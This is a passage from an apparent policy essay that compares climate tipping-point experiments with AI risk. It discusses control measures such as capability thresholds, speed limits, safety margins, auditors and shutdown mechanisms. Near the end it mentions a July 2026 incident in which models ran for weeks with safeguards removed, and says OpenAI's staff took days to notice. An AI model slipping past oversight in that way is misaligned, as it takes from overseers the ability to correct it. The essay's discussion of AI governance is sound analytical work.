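| 100–200 | €10–20 | 79.9 | 0 of 10 |

Both failures in the first row happened because one player gave far less than promised. In the last two rows, 16 of the 20 groups bought too few chips to have any chance of escaping, and the other four had at most a 20 percent chance.

Players who didn't know the threshold proposed higher targets than those who did (about 166 chips instead of 150), but most then gave less than they had pledged. Barrett and Dannenberg see the same pattern in climate diplomacy. In 2009 governments agreed to keep warming below 2°C and then made voluntary pledges that were almost certain to miss that goal.

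### Why a known threshold makes people pay

Suppose the threshold is 150 and everyone buys 15 chips. A player who holds back one €1 chip saves €0.95, after giving up €0.05 of the payout, but triggers the €15 loss. Holding back therefore loses money as long as the others do their share. Nobody gains by buying chips if nobody else does, so the players still have to trust each other, but they only have to coordinate on a result that all of them prefer.

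If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip bought within that range lowers the chance of catastrophe by only 1 percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer. A player who holds back a €1 chip is now €0.80 better off. The group would still gain from the chip, which costs €1 and brings each of the ten players €0.20. This is a prisoners' dilemma, in which each player gains by not contributing but everyone ends up worse off.

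In a follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) calculated that cooperation could survive only if the range of possible thresholds was no wider than the loss divided by the net cost of an expensive chip, which is 15/0.95, or 15.8 chips. They then compared five ranges. The results in the first and last rows below match those from 2012, so they don't separately confirm them.

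| Possible thresholds | Value to the buyer of the reduced risk from one chip | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15, if it is the deciding chip | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | €0.75 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | €0.50 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | €0.15 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Cooperation broke down between the second and third rows, as the theory predicted, because €0.75 no longer covers the €0.95 a chip costs. The other six groups in the second row each had at least a 30 percent chance of escaping.

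Climate science is a long way from that precision. Van Westen and colleagues cite a range of 1.4 to 8°C for the Atlantic circulation's threshold, and the width of that range exceeds the central estimate. Better forecasts could narrow the range considerably without changing any government's incentives.

The dividing line also depends on the stakes. If the catastrophe cost each player €150, the line would move to 158 chips, and a range of 100 to 200 would be narrow enough for cooperation. An uncertain threshold therefore need not defeat cooperation. Someone who believes a catastrophe would be vast has a selfish reason to help reduce its probability, even slightly. But the other players have to believe it too, and these experiments didn't test stakes that high.

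### A warning halfway through

Real warnings arrive after people have been making decisions for years. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested this with 240 people in groups of six. Each player started with $40 and could pay in up to $4 in each of ten rounds. Players lost 90 percent of their remaining money if the group's total fell short of the threshold.

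Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. The rest knew only that it was between $0 and $240, and an unexpected warning before round six narrowed that range for some of them. The table shows how many groups paid at least $120, which was the average threshold in every condition.

| Information about the threshold | Groups that paid at least $120 |
|---|---|
| Known to be $120 | 90% |
| $0–240 throughout | 30% |
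| Narrowed to $84–156 | 40% |
| Narrowed to $108–132 | 70% |

The precise warning raised payments in the second half of the game. But with only ten groups per condition, the difference between 70 and 30 percent could be due to chance. Only two of the ten groups that received the warning paid the $132 that would have guaranteed safety, although this required just $22 from each player. Hurlstone and colleagues conclude that a warning may help but probably needs other measures alongside it.

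These players also knew that every threshold in the range was equally likely. Nobody has such odds for a loss of control over AI. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* reports that studies disagree about whether groups do worse when they don't know the odds.

### Competitors who also want to be first

AI developers resemble the players in some ways, since each gains from pressing ahead and a serious loss of control could harm all of them. But a developer that holds back also loses customers, investors and influence to its rivals, whereas the games include no prize for being first. We can add one to the formula. If each chip a player does not buy also brings €1 of competitive advantage, the net cost of buying a chip rises from €0.95 to €1.95, and the dividing line falls from 15.8 chips to 7.7. Even the range of 145 to 155, which spans 10 chips, would then be too wide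 for cooperation. Competing developers would therefore need to know the threshold more precisely than the players do in order to cooperate, but AI research provides a less precise estimate.

In the games, a generous player could make up for a selfish one because only the total mattered. But if one developer's system could cause the catastrophe, the others could not make up for that developer's lack of restraint. If five developers each independently have a 90 percent chance of keeping an agreement, the chance that all five keep it is only 59 percent.

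The players also agreed that the catastrophe was real. Some AI developers may doubt that crossing a threshold would be catastrophic, or believe that the danger is smaller if they cross it before a less careful rival does. Knowing where the threshold is could even give developers with the second belief a reason to hurry.

There are fewer leading AI developers than countries that emit carbon dioxide, which could make an agreement easier to monitor. Barrett and Dannenberg point to a solution that doesn't require knowing where the threshold is. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, restricts trade with countries that stay out of it. If a country would lose more from these restrictions than it gains by staying out, joining is in its interest as long as others join. An AI agreement could similarly deny advanced chips or access to large markets to developers that refuse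 its terms. Such penalties work only if inspectors can detect violations, so Chan and colleagues want governments to develop the tools for verifying an agreement before they need one.

### Stopping at a level

The simplest rule is to stop, or take a specified precaution, when a quantity reaches a chosen level. The temperature limits in the Paris Agreement are an example. Kopp and colleagues consider these limits useful milestones even though they don't mark a boundary in the climate system. The chosen level therefore doesn't have to coincide with a natural threshold, but people must be able to measure it and have a reason to obey the rule.

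Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published safety frameworks with capability thresholds. A typical threshold is the ability to give someone without expertise substantial help in making a biological weapon. When a model reaches it, the company is supposed to strengthen its safeguards, such as protection against theft or misuse. A company can apply this rule without knowing where human control would fail, as long as it knows what its model can do.

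Measuring that level is difficult because models become too capable for their tests, and the company that runs the tests also profits from releasing the model. Competition can also weaken the rule. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025), Sophie Williams and colleagues note that AI companies increasingly assess marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to some baseline. That is reasonable for a single decision, since withholding a model does little good if an equally dangerous one is already available. But if the baseline is whatever rivals have released, it rises with every release. If each new model is allowed to add 10 percent to the existing risk, the risk can more than double after eight releases without any company breaking its rule.

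A level rule can also allow a temporary overshoot. PIK's *Global warming must peak below 2°C to limit tipping point risks* (2026) recommends returning quickly below 1.5°C after the peak and to about 1°C in the long term. Allowing an overshoot makes sense for ice sheets, which respond slowly enough to survive a brief one, but less sense for AI models whose weights anyone can download, because a developer can't recall the copies.

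### Limiting the speed

Chan and colleagues include a speed limit on the growth of AI capabilities among their proposals for steering an intelligence explosion. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has also called on the industry to "pace the frontier". Unlike a cap on capability, a speed limit can take effect before anyone agrees on how much capability is too much.

Regulators could limit the speed of AI progress, for example by allowing the length of the tasks that AI can complete to double only once a year. It has recently doubled every 3.6 months, so this would cut yearly growth from tenfold to twofold. But task length is measured mostly on software tasks, so a developer could obey the limit while its models improved quickly at something else. If the danger depends only on the level of capability, a speed limit would only delay it, though the delay could give people more time to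 notice and fix problems.

In the climate model used by van Westen and colleagues, the speed of warming determined whether the Atlantic circulation collapsed. To claim that AI's pace matters in the same way, we would need more than evidence that safeguards lag behind capability. Suppose AI capability rises by 12 points a year on some scale, and safeguards take six months to catch up with each increase. The safeguards will stay 6 points behind, or 3 points if capability rises half as fast. This gap grows in proportion to speed, has no threshold, and disappears when progress stops.

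Rate-induced tipping would look different. Above some critical speed, the gap would keep growing because falling behind would itself make it harder to catch up. Overseers might, for instance, lose the skills they need to correct a system while they wait for better tools. Three findings together would support the claim:

- The same increase in capability leaves control intact when it happens slowly but not when it happens quickly.
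- Control stays lost after capability stops rising.
- The people and institutions involved have a measurable recovery rate, from which researchers can predict the critical speed.

Researchers could start with a small experiment, randomly assigning some hospitals to introduce an AI tool over one month and others to introduce the same tool over two years. They would measure how long errors went uncorrected, then keep the tool unchanged and continue measuring. If the two groups ended up equally good at catching errors, the fast group had only lagged. If the fast group remained worse for years despite the same training, the speed of the introduction had probably done lasting damage. Such a result wouldn't establish a critical speed for a whole society, but it would be better evidence than an analogy with the ocean.

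### Keeping a margin and a way to halt

A more cautious rule is to stay well short of any suspected threshold and be able to stop quickly. The margin has to cover the progress made while people notice a problem and stop, plus any measurement error. Suppose a model improves by 2 points a month on a test that can be wrong by 4 points, and its developer needs two months to recognise a dangerous trend and another month to halt. The developer should then act at least 3 × 2 + 4 = 10 points before the suspected threshold. If progress doubles in speed, the margin has to grow to 16 points, though a faster halt would reduce it.

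Several of the proposals by Chan and colleagues would shorten these delays. Auditors would work inside AI companies, and the companies would have to report how much of their research AI performs, how fast AI is improving, how they divide their research spending and whether they use AI in high-stakes research decisions. Chan and colleagues also recommend monitoring high-stakes experiments and having a way to shut them down, and they want AI research in general to take place in secure, isolated environments. The July 2026 incident, which OpenAI's staff didn't notice for days, suggests that detecting a problem can take much longer than pressing a switch.

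The experiments give little reason to expect people to keep a margin voluntarily. When the threshold lay between 100 and 200 chips, the best joint strategy was to buy 200 and remove the risk completely, but no group came close. Developers would be similarly tempted to leave the margin to others, since all of them benefit from it while the one that stops early bears much of the loss. A margin rule therefore needs enforcement as much as a level rule does.

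These rules work better in combination. A developer could continue at a limited speed, add safeguards at agreed levels, and keep the ability to halt in case those levels are wrong. Reporting and the ability to halt depend least on where the threshold is, so they are the easiest to justify now. Speed limits are harder to justify because they delay the benefits of AI whether or not there is a threshold.

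### The case against the phrase

Decision-makers also have to explain their choices to the public, and some climate scientists think the term "tipping point" makes this harder. Kopp and colleagues object that researchers now apply it to things as different as ocean currents, electric cars and food waste. They also point out that people disagree about which changes are desirable. In 2023, for example, the head of OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries, warned that pressure against fossil fuels might reach "a tipping point with irreversible consequences", which many climate negotiators would have welcomed.

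Their second objection is that fear attracts attention without leading to action. Policy often changes after a visible crisis, such as a flood or a heat wave, whereas an ice sheet can pass its threshold without anyone noticing. Kopp told Grist that nobody will announce that today is the day the West Antarctic ice sheet is collapsing. People who believe that disaster begins at 1.5°C may also stop trusting scientists if they see nothing dramatic happen when warming reaches that level. Kopp and colleagues suggest the phrase "potential surprises" for severe outcomes whose probability nobody knows.

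Timothy Lenton, who helped introduce tipping points to climate science, told Grist that tipping points are real and well established, and that readers of the paper might wrongly conclude that they don't exist. Lenton also said that the paper misrepresented efforts to define the term clearly, and that in Lenton's experience the idea helps people understand the risks.

The two sides disagree less about physics than this exchange suggests. Kopp and colleagues accept that ice sheets can pass a point of no return, but they object to grouping so many different processes under one name. The evidence on how the public reacts is thin. Kopp and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who read about tipping points and people who read about gradual climate change didn't differ significantly in whether they thought climate change was controllable or action would be effective. This is evidence against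 the hope that the phrase "tipping point" motivates people, but it also gives little support to the fear that it makes them give up. The games offer some support for Lenton, since Hurlstone and colleagues cite research in which groups cooperated more with an uncertain threshold than with none.

Börner and Dijkstra (2026), in *To tip or not to tip*, would keep the term but define it more strictly. They warn that loose use could discredit it, as happened to catastrophe theory, a mathematical account of sudden change that was fashionable in the 1970s. They define a tipping event as a lasting change that a reinforcing feedback drives out of proportion to its cause. To test for one, researchers check whether a system has stopped responding in proportion to its driver, whether the new behaviour lasts at least as long as the transition did, and whether a known feedback explains it. The change need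 not be abrupt or irreversible. But because the test requires persistence, it can confirm a tipping event only afterwards. If a transition took two years, researchers would need at least two more years of data.

### "Tipping point" in the AI debate

TIME's September 2026 cover story, *The AI Tipping Point*, would not meet that definition. Perrigo wrote it after a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic over safety concerns, and its subtitle refers to the industry's alarm and the struggle to turn warnings into action. Opinion about AI is therefore what might be tipping. That is a legitimate everyday use of the phrase, but a reader could easily think the headline meant that the technology itself had reached a point of no return.

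In *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026) argue that claims of an imminent AI apocalypse are spurious, and that the greater danger is that the race to build AI as capable as people will hasten a climate tipping point. They expect AI to account for 3 percent of the world's energy consumption by 2030, with fossil fuels supplying most of the extra demand.

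Hattiangadi and colleagues mainly argue that nobody knows how to build such an AI. They object that Chan and colleagues don't specify what progress would produce an intelligence explosion, and that unknown bottlenecks could prevent one. This is a good reason to distrust confident dates. But Hattiangadi and colleagues also conclude that the probability of catastrophe must be tiny, which doesn't follow, because nobody knows whether those bottlenecks would prevent an intelligence explosion. They also ask why machines should be able to discover what their makers can't, but AI systems have already proved theorems that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove.

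Hattiangadi and colleagues also treat uncertainty about climate differently from uncertainty about AI. They call for an 18 percent cut in greenhouse gas emissions before the end of the decade, even though the thresholds for climate tipping are uncertain too. Part of the difference is fair, because scientists have measured many climate feedbacks and have evidence of past ice-sheet collapses, while nobody has a record of past losses of control over advanced AI. Weaker evidence justifies a lower or less certain estimate of the risk, but not treating it as negligible.

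They argue that the models in the July 2026 incident were not rogue agents and that OpenAI was fully responsible, because it removed many safeguards and left the models running for weeks with inadequate supervision. Someone who accepts this account has good reason to support outside auditors, reporting duties and a reliable way to halt a test, even if they think an AI apocalypse is a fantasy.
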